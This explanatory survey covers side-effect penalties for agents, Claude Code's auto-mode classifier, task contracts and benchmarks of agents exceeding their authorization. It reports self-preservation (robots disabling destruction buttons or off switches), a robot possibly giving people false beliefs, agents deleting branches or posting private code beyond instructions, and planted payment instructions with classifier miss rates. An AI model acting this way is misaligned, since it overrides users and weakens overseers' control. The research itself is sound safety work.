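The savings were larger in the restaurant, where the robots had different abilities. This fits the results with the peanuts and the salt. But Talukder and colleagues measured the cost of completing tasks, and much of it came from things like dirty bowls, which a robot can wash. We can't tell from these results whether the method would protect a vase. The method also covers only tasks that the robots may receive, and those tasks might not involve the baker's starter.

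Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, go back to counting a very wide range of goals, but for people instead of the robot. Like *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which also builds on people's ability to attain many possible goals, their method doesn't require the robot to learn what anyone actually wants. They define a person's power, measured in bits, as

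power = log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals g, of C(g)²

C(g) is the probability that the person would attain goal g, discounted for delay and allowing for the mistakes people make. Squaring it gives more weight to goals the person can attain reliably. If the 100 goals in the kitchen example are the baker's, the baker starts with 6.34 bits. That falls to 6.31 after the eggs break, 6.24 after the vase breaks as well, and 3.02 after a fire.

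In this approach the robot has no separate task reward. It follows an instruction because people who can give it instructions can attain more goals. Permission for an irreversible effect therefore comes from the instruction. Once the robot acts on an order, the person can no longer take it back, so the robot has a reason to check first. For a person who gives the wrong order 10% of the time, Heitzig and Potham calculate that the robot should ask for confirmation once and then obey. A baker who asked for an omelette would have to say so twice, a minor inconvenience compared with losing the starter by mistake.

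The measure can also justify behaviour that people may not want. Using a small mathematical model, Heitzig and Potham predict that such a robot would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help. They also hypothesise, without formal analysis, that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them cooperate. They leave tests in realistic environments to later work. As a compromise, they suggest that the robot could start with all goals equally likely and gradually give more weight to those that people seem to have. A baker who fed the starter every week would then be giving the robot evidence that the starter matters more than the dust.

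## Separating the agent's effects from what would have happened anyway

A reward for keeping future tasks achievable does not depend on who made a task impossible. Suppose one slice of bread is left and the baker is about to eat it. Once the baker eats it, the robot can no longer toast it or make a sandwich with it, so the robot loses as much reward as if it had dropped the slice in the sink. The robot can avoid this loss by taking the bread from the baker. Krakovna and colleagues described this flaw in their basic reward in 2020 and proposed a fix.

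Their smallest example has only two states, which could be "slice on the plate" and "slice eaten". If the robot does nothing, the baker eats the slice at the next step. If the robot holds on to the plate, the slice stays there. Each state is the goal of one possible future task. While the slice is on the plate both goals are achievable, but after the baker has eaten it only one is. If the two tasks are equally likely and γ is 0.99, the robot collects about 0.985β from the next step onwards by holding the plate, and only 0.495β by letting the baker eat. In general, interfering pays whenever

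F(on the plate) > (1 − γ) × F(eaten)

where F is the probability of each future task. With γ at 0.99, the robot leaves the baker alone only if a task that needs the slice gone is at least 100 times as likely as one that needs the slice.

### Defining interference

The formal definition starts from a baseline policy, written π′, which describes what the agent does by default. Usually this is nothing. Interference means departing from the default for any purpose other than the current task. To test for it, Krakovna and colleagues set the task reward to zero everywhere, so that the agent earns only the auxiliary reward. A policy π is then worth

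W(π) = the expected sum, over all steps T, of γᵀ × the auxiliary reward at step T

An auxiliary reward creates an interference incentive if some policy π_int has W(π_int) > W(π′), meaning that a robot with no task can earn more reward by doing something than by following its default. The robot holding the baker's plate has this incentive, because 0.985β is more than 0.495β.

### The reference agent

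The remedy is to count a future task only to the extent that the robot could also have done it after following its default. The calculation has four steps.

1. The robot has spent T steps on its current task and reached some state s.
2. A simulation runs the baseline policy from the original starting state for the same T steps and reaches a state s′. This is how the kitchen would look if the robot had done nothing.
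3. The method draws a possible future task and imagines two agents attempting it as well as they can. One starts from s, and the other, the reference agent, starts from s′.
4. Whichever agent reaches the goal first waits there. The robot earns the reward for that task only when both have arrived.

If the robot needs n steps and the reference agent needs n′, the reward arrives after the larger of the two numbers. In a deterministic world, where every action has one certain result, the task is therefore worth the smaller of the two discounted values:

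V(s, s′) = min(γⁿ, γⁿ′)

If γ is 0.9, a goal that is 5 steps away for the robot and 3 steps away for the reference agent is worth 0.59, the smaller of 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 and 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. A goal that the reference agent cannot reach is worth nothing to either agent.

| Future goal | Robot's steps | Reference agent's steps | Basic value | Value with the reference agent | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
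| Wash the pan | 5 | 3 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Sweep the floor | 3 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Toast the slice the robot hid | 4 | never | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |
| Put flowers in the vase the robot broke | never | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |

The robot gained 0.66 by hiding the slice from the baker under the basic reward, but now gains nothing by doing so. It still loses 0.53 for breaking the vase, because the reference agent's vase is intact.

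The last column shows relative reachability, the penalty that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018 and that Shah and colleagues compared with RLSP. It is the average, over all possible states, of max(0, γⁿ′ − γⁿ). In every row, the last two columns add up to γⁿ′. The robot can't change that sum, because the reference agent follows the default whatever the robot does. So in a deterministic world, maximizing the reward also minimizes the penalty, provided both methods use the same baseline. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna said that relative reachability had seemed a bit ad hoc, and that it was reassuring to arrive at nearly the same measure by starting from future tasks.

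### What the proof covers

Krakovna and colleagues prove that the modified reward creates no interference incentive in deterministic worlds. The larger of n and n′ is never less than n′, so no policy can make a future task worth more than γⁿ′. A robot that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so it gets exactly γⁿ′ for every task at every step. No other policy can do better, whatever the distribution of future tasks.

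The proof does not extend to worlds with chance events. In the paper's example, a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The robot should not stop the person, and should not break the vase itself when the person leaves it intact. But the method draws separate random outcomes for the robot and the reference agent. Suppose a task that needs the vase is worth 1 if the vase survives in both outcomes. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if the robot does nothing and 0.9 if it guards the vase, so the robot again has an incentive to interfere.

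In a simulation, one solution is to give both agents the same luck by reusing the random seed, the number that determines all chance events. Doing nothing and guarding the vase are then both worth 0.9. A real kitchen has no seed, and Krakovna and colleagues did not know how to do this outside a simulation. Lindner and colleagues, in their review of side-effect penalties, prefer to compare the probability of each outcome with and without the agent. This would also remove the incentive to guard the vase. However, a robot that guarded it anyway could then break it in one run out of ten, and the vase would still survive as often as it does by default.

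Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, also objected that the definition identifies the best behaviour for an agent with no task but doesn't rank the alternatives when the agent has a task. Krakovna agreed that the definition was not the final answer. For example, a guest might smell the robot's omelette, come in and finish the bread. The reference agent cooked nothing, so it still has the bread, and the robot can earn more reward by keeping the guest out. The proof allows this because the robot would have left the guest alone if nobody had asked for an omelette.

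### The Sushi test

The interference experiment is set in a small conveyor-belt restaurant. After each of the agent's moves, the belt carries a dish of sushi one square, and a person eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square. It can take the fastest route without touching the dish, or a longer route on which it pushes the dish off the belt. The table gives the average number of interferences per episode that Krakovna and colleagues found after training.

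| Future task reward | Without the reference agent | With the reference agent |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 0 |
| Learned by a neural network | 0.64 | 0.05 |

The exact results roughly match the theory's predictions. The learned results are more informative because the proof doesn't cover a network's errors. The agents also had to learn from experience what happens when they wait, and they assumed that nothing changes in states where they had never waited. The remaining 0.05 has an uncertainty of only 0.01 over 50 agents. The uncertainty would be larger if two or three agents had taken the sushi every time, so it is more likely that many agents took it occasionally.

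Adding the reference agent did not change the number of side effects in the vase, box and coin grids. Nothing in those grids moves unless the agent moves it, so there were no outside changes to filter out. No grid combined a task that requires irreversible effects with changes the agent doesn't cause, as a kitchen would if the robot had to break eggs while a baker was about to eat the bread.

In an earlier version of the test, whether agents interfered depended on the baseline against which their effects were measured. In a 2019 revision of their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tried relative reachability and attainable utility with several baselines. Agents that compared the restaurant with its starting state took the sushi off the belt, while agents that compared it with what would have happened if they had done nothing left the sushi there. Agents with a simple penalty for making the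 starting state unreachable also left the sushi alone, but only because the belt makes that state unreachable whatever they do.

### Inaction since the start or since the last step

"What would have happened anyway" can mean what would have happened if the agent had never acted, or if it had skipped only its latest action. The 2019 revision favoured the second meaning, called the stepwise baseline. The first can encourage offsetting, such as rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt for a reward and then putting it back on the belt. The stepwise baseline includes the rescued vase as soon as it is safe.

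The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, it would have broken anyway. The usual correction is an inaction rollout, in which the agent simulates doing nothing from both the present state and the baseline state and is penalized for any difference between the two futures.

Krakovna and colleagues found in 2020 that this correction isn't enough. In their example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. Suppose the agent loses 2 points for a broken vase and 0.01 for the time it takes to close the door.

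| Plan | Penalty, compared with the last step | Penalty, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the door open, vase breaks | 2 | 2 |
| Close the door, vase survives | 2 | 0 |

With the stepwise baseline, the agent receives the penalty of 2 when it opens the door, because the rollout predicts the broken vase. Closing the door doesn't undo that penalty, so the agent leaves it open to avoid the 0.01 time penalty. The other baseline compares the house with one where the door stayed shut, which makes closing it well worth the time. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend comparing with inaction since the start. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, because that baseline counts each action's effects once and never penalizes an agent for waiting.

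Comparing with the start again gives the agent a reason to return the vase to the belt after rescuing it. Krakovna and colleagues would use the task reward to prevent this. If the agent receives reward at every step while the vase is safe, instead of once for the rescue, it loses reward by putting the vase back. Lindner and colleagues doubt that this is enough. The finished state can have harmful side effects of its own, and a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also make it ignore those side effects. Many tasks have no finished state to reward. An agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing also has a reason to avoid being switched off.

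The 2019 experiments showed another problem with off switches. In one grid, the agent could disable a switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. Agents disabled the switch when they were penalized only for losing options, compared with having done nothing since the start. Agents that were also penalized for gaining options did not. The reference agent's filter also counts only losses, so it gives the robot no credit for having more options than it would have had by default, but doesn't discourage it from acquiring them.

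The comparison also becomes stranger the longer an agent runs. A robot that has worked in a kitchen for a year has to estimate what the kitchen would be like if it had done nothing all year. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, warn against undoing old changes, because people may have made decisions that depend on them. If the robot put up a shelf last spring and the baker now keeps the starter on it, removing the shelf could cause more disruption than leaving it up. They suggest that the agent could plan over a limited period and compare its effects with what would have happened if it had been inactive since the period began. The robot would then close the door on its way to the store and leave the shelf alone, but damage that appears after the period ends would not be penalized.

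### When doing nothing is not neutral

Every version of the filter must define what it means for the agent to do nothing. In a gridworld, it means taking an action that leaves the agent where it is, but in a car on a winding road, doing nothing causes a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent driving with the stepwise baseline could spill coffee on the seats without a penalty, since a crash would have been worse. Comparing with the start doesn't help if the agent took over from a human driver while the car was moving. Inaction rollouts have a similar flaw, which Lindner and colleagues illustrate with an agent that can plan a jump but not the landing, because the rollout assumes it does nothing after take-off.

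Researchers disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues think it should be a safe policy, while Krakovna and colleagues think it only has to represent what happens by default. If the default is bad, that isn't a side effect, because the agent did not cause it. This reasoning seems right for a robot that has just arrived, but much less so for one that people have come to rely on.

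Whether the filter protects the starter can depend on how long the task lasts. Suppose the robot's task is to run the kitchen for two months, including feeding the starter, and the baker has stopped thinking about it. If the robot did nothing, the starter would die, so the reference agent eventually can't complete any task that needs it. From then on, the filter gives the robot no reward for having kept the starter alive, and the robot could pour it away without losing any reward. If the task is to make a single omelette, the starter would survive even if the robot did nothing, so the filter still protects it.

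A realistic simulation might include a baker who notices the idle robot and starts feeding the jar again. But it is hard to know how many such reactions to include. One participant in the discussion of *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* observed that people imagine everyone would just accept an AI that did nothing, when they would more likely conclude that the design doesn't work and try another.

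The same difficulty arises outside research on side effects. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm of a decision by how much better off someone would have been under a default decision, which somebody has to supply. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy to compare an agent with one that always hands the decision to a human. This would suit the starter better, since the baker would be deciding whether to feed it. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a contract specify the default in advance, as the action that serves the same intent while committing the agent to as little as possible. For an agent about to send an email, that might be saving a draft. This prevents the operator from picking whichever default makes the agent's action look harmless,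 but it requires someone to write a default for each kind of action, which isn't necessary when the default is to do nothing.

### Filtering a whitelist

The same comparison is the obvious fix for a clingy whitelist agent. If the baker would have stirred the starter into some dough anyway, the robot's penalty falls from 2 to 0 and it has no reason to hide the jar. The short proof also applies here, showing that in a deterministic world a robot that does nothing incurs no penalty, and no policy can incur a lower one.

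However, the proof again covers only a robot without a task, and a robot that cooks is still penalized for how people react. Turner designed the version in *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* to avoid this. For each step of its plan, the agent simulates stopping just before that step and just after it. The penalty covers changes that appear only in the second simulation and also occur when the agent carries out the whole plan. Without that last condition, a robot that pushed a vase off a table and then caught it would be penalized as if the vase had broken. The number of simulations grows with the length of the plan but not with the number of people. This version still rewards manipulating people, while comparing with inaction since the start can encourage offsetting. One commenter wondered whether some combination of the two could avoid both problems, but nobody in the discussion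 worked one out.

The agent also has to decide when a change in one kitchen counts as the same change in the other. Turner's strictest rule requires the same object, the same change and the same moment, so a robot that caught one falling vase would still be penalized for smashing a different one. But the rule would also penalize the robot for delaying the baker by a minute, because the starter would go into the dough at 9:01 instead of 9:00. A looser rule would not penalize the delay, but it would make it easier to pass off new damage as something that would have happened anyway.

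Turner also considered dropping the list and penalizing every departure from the changes that would have happened by default. He thought this might be even better than whitelisting, but it would commit the agent to a single course of events. Making an omelette is also a departure from the default, so the robot would need some other way to distinguish breaking eggs from breaking the vase. Even with the list in place, the filter doesn't protect a jar of starter that the robot mistakes for old batter.

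## How language-model agents are told which destructive actions are allowed

A language-model agent working on someone's computer can delete files, send messages and spend money, often after a single sentence of instruction. Suppose a programmer types "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a program, so the task requires deleting something. But the programmer hasn't specified which branches count as old, or whether to delete only the copies on their own machine or also those on a server the whole team uses. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described an agent that interpreted such a request too broadly and deleted branches from the server. In another case, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else.

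In both cases the software made the action possible. The user's instruction permits a smaller set of actions, called the authorization scope. *Agent Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent assigned to analyse data, which may not use a payment tool even if it has access to one. The scope can also change over time. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Operation, Different Permission* that an agent may issue refunds while it has delegated authority to do so, but not after that authority is withdrawn.

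### From asking every time to auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93% of these requests according to the March post, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off.

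In Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, a second language model, called the classifier, reviews actions instead of the user. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reported its March release for Team plans. Auto mode became the default on most plans on August 14 and later on all plans, which *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirmed in a check on November 12. The default applies to interactive sessions, while unattended runs started by a script still begin in manual mode. In late October, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most of its other apps.

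### The order of decision

Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the current documentation, describes a fixed order in which the first matching step decides.

1. Claude Code checks the action against rules that the user or their organization has written. An allow rule lets it run, a deny rule blocks it and an ask rule brings up a prompt.
2. Reading files and editing files in the project folder pass automatically, apart from some protected files such as Claude Code's own settings. The first attempt to read outside the folder prompts the user.
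3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and web requests.

The written rules match the text of a command, so a user can, for example, allow the command that runs a project's tests. Auto mode suspends allow rules that are broad enough to permit any code, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. An allow rule also cannot approve a deletion that Claude Code recognizes as targeting a critical folder, such as the user's home directory. In a terminal, the user has two minutes to approve such a deletion before Claude Code refuses it.

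Edits to the project are allowed automatically because people can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of files. This follows the old idea of letting an agent do whatever somebody can undo, which suits programming better than cooking, where many steps can't be reversed. The protection only covers files that version control tracks.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and most of the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages that the agent has read, so it can't mistake text planted in them for the user's permission. But if the agent cancels job 123, the classifier can't tell whether that number came from a search or the agent made it up.

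Anthropic also tried showing the classifier only the agent's actions. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for. The classifier therefore needs the user's own words to identify much of what is allowed.

### Soft denials, exceptions and hard denials

The classifier follows rules written in ordinary prose, and Anthropic arranges them in four tiers.

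- Hard-deny rules block an action whatever the user says. The built-in one forbids sending private data to outsiders, and organizations can add their own.
- Soft-deny rules block destructive actions unless something clears them. They cover force-pushing, which overwrites the shared history of a project, and destroying files that existed before the session.
- Allow rules are exceptions to the soft denials. One permits installing software that the project already lists as required.
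- Explicit user intent clears any remaining soft denial if the user's message directly and specifically describes the action.

These allow rules are separate from the ones in the first step, which match a command's text and take effect before the classifier runs.

Under the fourth tier, "clean up the repo" does not authorize a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. The message must also name whatever makes the action dangerous, so "you can force-push" is too vague unless the message also identifies the branch. An approval covers one action unless the user makes it a standing approval.

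Read literally, this standard would stop a robot from breaking eggs when somebody asks for an omelette, because the request doesn't mention eggs. A rule allowing the use of ordinary ingredients would fix this. The baker would then need to name only unusual losses, such as throwing out the starter.

Restrictions need less precision. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes that the default rules would allow, and the agent can't lift the restriction by deciding for itself that a condition has been met. But the restriction exists only in the conversation, so it can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

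Suppose a user asks Claude Code to clean up a project and fix a failing test.

| Proposed action | What decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the faulty file in the project | automatic pass | runs |
| Run the tests, for which the user has an allow rule | written allow rule | runs |
| Install software that the project lists as required | exception to the soft denials | runs |
| Permanently delete a folder that was there before the session | soft denial | blocked unless the user names the folder |
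| Force-push the branch | soft denial | blocked unless the user names the push and the branch |
| Send customer records to an outside website | hard denial | blocked whatever the user says |

Prose rules can express conditions that permission patterns cannot. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security instructions that programmers write for Claude Code in their projects. An automated count found that the built-in permission patterns could express 16.6% of them, and human labels suggest the true share is lower. For example, "Never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, which permission patterns do not inspect.

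Anthropic has changed the defaults since March. It blocked the agent from pushing changes directly to a project's main branch then, but allows this now. The published list of blocked actions has grown from just over 20 rules to more than 40 entries. Because Anthropic decides what an instruction covers when the user hasn't spelled it out, the same instruction may permit different actions in March and in December.

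### After a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason, usually the name of the rule, and looks for a safer way to do the task. The user gets a notification and can approve a retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the next action. If the classifier gives no usable answer, Claude Code blocks the action.

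A mistaken block usually means the agent has to retry once. In an unattended run, where there is nobody to ask, the March design ended the run at the limit, whereas the current version refuses the action and lets the agent carry on. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working instead of stopping for clarifying questions. Zhang and colleagues' robot instead asks about unknown features when the answer could improve its plan.

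### What Anthropic measured

The March post reported error rates on three sets of actions: 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The classifier first runs a quick filter that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower check that reasons about whatever the filter flagged.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real oversteps missed | Artificial leaks missed |
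|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but misses more of the dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate represents only about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate for actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic calls this a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably a step back for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

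In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to shared code, and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

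Some models do much better when the permission is clear. Jing and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios, each placing one operation in four contexts, two of which permitted it. The contexts differed only in the evidence of permission, such as whether a grant was still active. Two of the eight reviewing systems they tested judged all 160 test cases correctly. A third, which screens for harmful content, approved 72 of the 80 forbidden operations, presumably because an operation such as a refund looks harmless whether or not anyone has authorized it. In a separate set of 1,215 access requests, adding a second reviewer removed the best system's only wrong approval but caused 171 requests that should have passed to be rejected.

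In August Anthropic published a controlled comparison between auto mode and people. It hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Auto mode judged the same commands.

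| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but auto mode's rate stayed the same.

A gap this large can't be chance, but the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Real users may be more careful, although their 97% approval rate suggests that many aren't. They do seem to pay attention to bigger decisions, since they reject 39% of Claude Code's plans. The study also used clearly dangerous commands, so it mostly measured whether people and the classifier noticed danger. The 52 real cases are a small sample, but they are a better guide to whether a vague request covers a destructive step.

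Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Separately, the safety company Apollo Research supplied artificial attacks to test the classifier. It missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the project, such as whether the code was public.

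### Writing the permission down as a contract

Auto mode has no separate record of what the current task permits, so the classifier works it out again from the conversation each time. Several research systems from 2026 instead start with a task contract. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines this contract as K = (O, S, R, T). The table shows the four parts for the paper's example of paying an invoice and for an omelette.

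| Part | Meaning | Invoice | Omelette |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | objective | pay the invoice | make an omelette |
| S | permitted scope and operations | one bank transfer | break eggs, use the stove |
| R | authorized resources or recipients | account B | three eggs and the pan |
| T | required answer or end condition | the bank confirms payment | the omelette is on the plate |

An operation or target is "licensed" only if K permits it. Let G be everything the agent reads while it works, such as documents and web pages. An action is admissible when its operation and target are licensed and K or G supports its other details.

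Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the invoice to account B, but the invoice contains an instruction to pay account C instead. The agent may take the amount from the invoice, because G can supply details, but it may not take the recipient from there, so a transfer to C isn't licensed. Similarly, a recipe that called for sourdough starter would not license the robot to use the baker's jar.

PROVISO applies this definition with a small neural network rather than a fixed rule. The network is trained on examples with known outcomes, and it compares the proposed action with an alternative. If the only alternative is to refuse, the network estimates the probability p that the action is unsafe. Refusing is right with probability p and running the action is right with probability 1 − p, so refusing is better when p is above 0.5. The designer can change this threshold, for instance raising it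 to block fewer harmless actions. If the alternative is another plan, such as paying account B, the system can choose that plan and still pay the invoice.

On one benchmark of about 700 tool calls, PROVISO missed one unsafe call and blocked five harmless ones, for an accuracy of 99.2%, compared with 92.5% for the best rival. In tests where documents contained planted instructions, the attacker succeeded in 0.28% of attempts, and the agent still completed 85% of its tasks. However, Yan and colleagues trained a separate network for each benchmark and didn't test whether one would work in a new setting. The definition rules out any operation the contract doesn't permit, but the network only approximates that rule from the cases it was trained on.

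Other systems enforce the contract directly. In *Agenra* (2026), both the user and the application must permit an effect, and each limits how often it may occur. If the user permits two emails and the application permits one, the software rejects the second email. A limit like this would specify how many eggs an agent may break when it is told that "eggs may break".

*TraceGrant* (2026) fixes the contract before the agent starts and requires a rule for where each recipient, account, file and amount may come from. Because users can't supply every detail in advance, *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) lets information found during the task fill in what the contract leaves open, but not add new permissions. A contract could therefore permit cancelling the user's own job and let a search supply the job number, which auto mode's classifier has no way to check. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond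 Your Authorization* (2026) uses contracts to build tests, pairing each instruction with criteria for completing it and a list of actions that would go beyond it.

Someone still has to turn the user's one-sentence request into a contract. If software misreads "clean up old branches" as permission to delete branches on the server, strict enforcement of the contract will allow the deletion. But a person could read the contract and correct it before the agent deletes anything.

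### Lists, inferences and actions that nobody foresaw

Auto mode and task contracts combine whitelists with inferred exemptions, and they treat an unforeseen action differently.

| Mechanism | Source of the permission | An action nobody foresaw |
|---|---|---|
| Written allow rule | whitelist of commands, from the user or organization | doesn't match, so the next step decides |
| Automatic pass | Anthropic's whitelist of action types | runs unreviewed if it is a read or an ordinary project edit |
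| Exception to a soft denial | whitelist in prose, from Anthropic, the organization or the user | depends on how the classifier interprets the wording |
| Explicit user intent | inferred from the user's messages | stays blocked if a soft denial covers it |
| Enforced task contract | whitelist for one task, often inferred from the request | refused |
| PROVISO | learned from labelled outcomes | depends on what the network learned from other cases |

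Turner's whitelist penalizes every change of class that it doesn't list. The classifier's rules mostly list what to block instead, and under the published order of precedence, an action that matches no deny rule would apparently run. The deny rules reduce the risk of this default by covering broad kinds of effect, so nobody has to foresee each object that needs protection.

Suppose a project contains a folder called "old_results" with the only copy of a year's measurements. Like the jar of starter, it looks like something to throw away, and no rule mentions it. The soft denial against destroying files that existed before the session still applies, because a user who asks the agent to "clean up this project" hasn't named the folder. If the classifier applies the rule correctly, the agent won't delete the folder even if it misjudges the folder's value. The drawback is that the user must also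 name real rubbish before the agent can delete it.

The rules are less likely to prevent kinds of harm that their writers didn't anticipate. An office agent that accepted a supplier's offer by email would destroy no files and leak no secrets, but it might commit the company to a purchase. The classifier might catch this because it is also supposed to block whatever goes beyond the user's request, but it would then depend entirely on the kind of inference that caused most of the misses Anthropic examined. An enforced contract that permitted only reading and drafting emails would stop the message even if nobody had thought about suppliers.

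Both approaches depend on knowing what an action will do, which the text of a command doesn't always show. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaning command that removes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because each project defines "clean" differently. The paper's system runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace, shows a reviewing model what changed, and restores the earlier state if the reviewer objects. In the paper's tests, this reduced both harm and mistaken blocks. The system can't try out emails or payments this way, because restoring the copy wouldn't undo them, so it cuts the copy off from the network and reports any attempted connection to the reviewer.

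## How often language-model agents stay within what a task allows

Auto mode and task contracts are meant to catch an agent that does more than its instructions permit. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* measures how often agents do this when nothing stops them. In its opening example, a user asks an agent only to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of messages. The deleted messages were all promotions, so she lost nothing important.

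The researchers collected 44 real cases like this from forums, news reports, legal and policy documents and research papers. They turned each into a task with an instruction, criteria for completing it and one or more named actions that would go beyond what the task allows. They then expanded the set to 286 tasks, called AuthorizationBench, by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent. In one task, the user wants help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. One agent posted the user's private code there from the user's account, then reported the correct fix.

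The test software doesn't block the forbidden action, and it always leaves a permitted way to finish the task. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and refuses any forbidden action it proposes, but never volunteers a warning. A language model then judges each run. A person checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with 97 of them on whether the agent had overstepped.

The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at low and high reasoning effort. They tested each model in three agent frameworks, which give a model its tools and carry out its commands. They ran every task once in each of the 24 configurations, for a total of 6,864 runs.

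Agents overstepped what the task allowed in 19.2% of runs. The lowest rate was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in the same framework. Agents completed 92.2% of the tasks and overstepped in 19.1% of the completed runs, so users could infer almost nothing from a finished task about whether the agent had kept to its instructions.

The researchers also ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration. The agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of these sets of three runs. If oversteps happened at random at the overall rate, the figure would be about 47%, so a given agent seems to overstep on the same tasks each time.

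### What changes the rate

| Condition | Runs with an overstep |
|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% |
| High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
| The overstep would do direct harm | 17.9% |
| The overstep would do no direct harm | 20.8% |
| Malicious instructions planted in the task | 17.6% |
| Ordinary pressure | 23.5% |

More reasoning made no difference overall. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, but Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%.

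The comparison of harmful and harmless oversteps uses 91 pairs of tasks that differ only in whether overstepping would cause harm. The 2.9-point gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). Each pair has 24 runs on each side, and runs of the same task tend to have similar outcomes, so treating all the runs as independent would wrongly make the gap look significant. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly overstepped less when doing so would cause harm.

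Ordinary pressures include an expired instruction that still looks valid, an urgent item next to the one the user mentioned, and a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut. Across 87 pairs, these pressures led to more overstepping than planted instructions did (p = 0.002), possibly because developers train models to distrust planted instructions, while an urgent item looks like part of the job.

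### How much of this is hard to undo

AuthorizationBench counts archiving an email and permanently deleting one as the same kind of failure. Of the 1,315 runs in which an agent overstepped, 481 came from tasks where overstepping did no direct harm, such as adding a reaction to the user's own proposed code change.

The benchmark's ten categories of direct harm include data loss, which covers destroying, overwriting or altering important content in a way that is difficult to reverse. The paper gives no separate rate for data loss, and the rate for all harmful oversteps is a poor substitute because it includes repairable service outages as well as irreversible leaks. The 19.2% therefore measures how often agents ignore the limits of an instruction, and the rate of permanent damage must be lower. The rate for ordinary office work is probably lower too, because the tasks grew out of cases where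 an agent had already gone wrong.

### Files that agents damaged

Better evidence about permanent damage comes from Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. They collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where programmers report software bugs, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. They based their damage figures on 207 of the reports (158 confirmed incidents and 49 demonstrated attacks).

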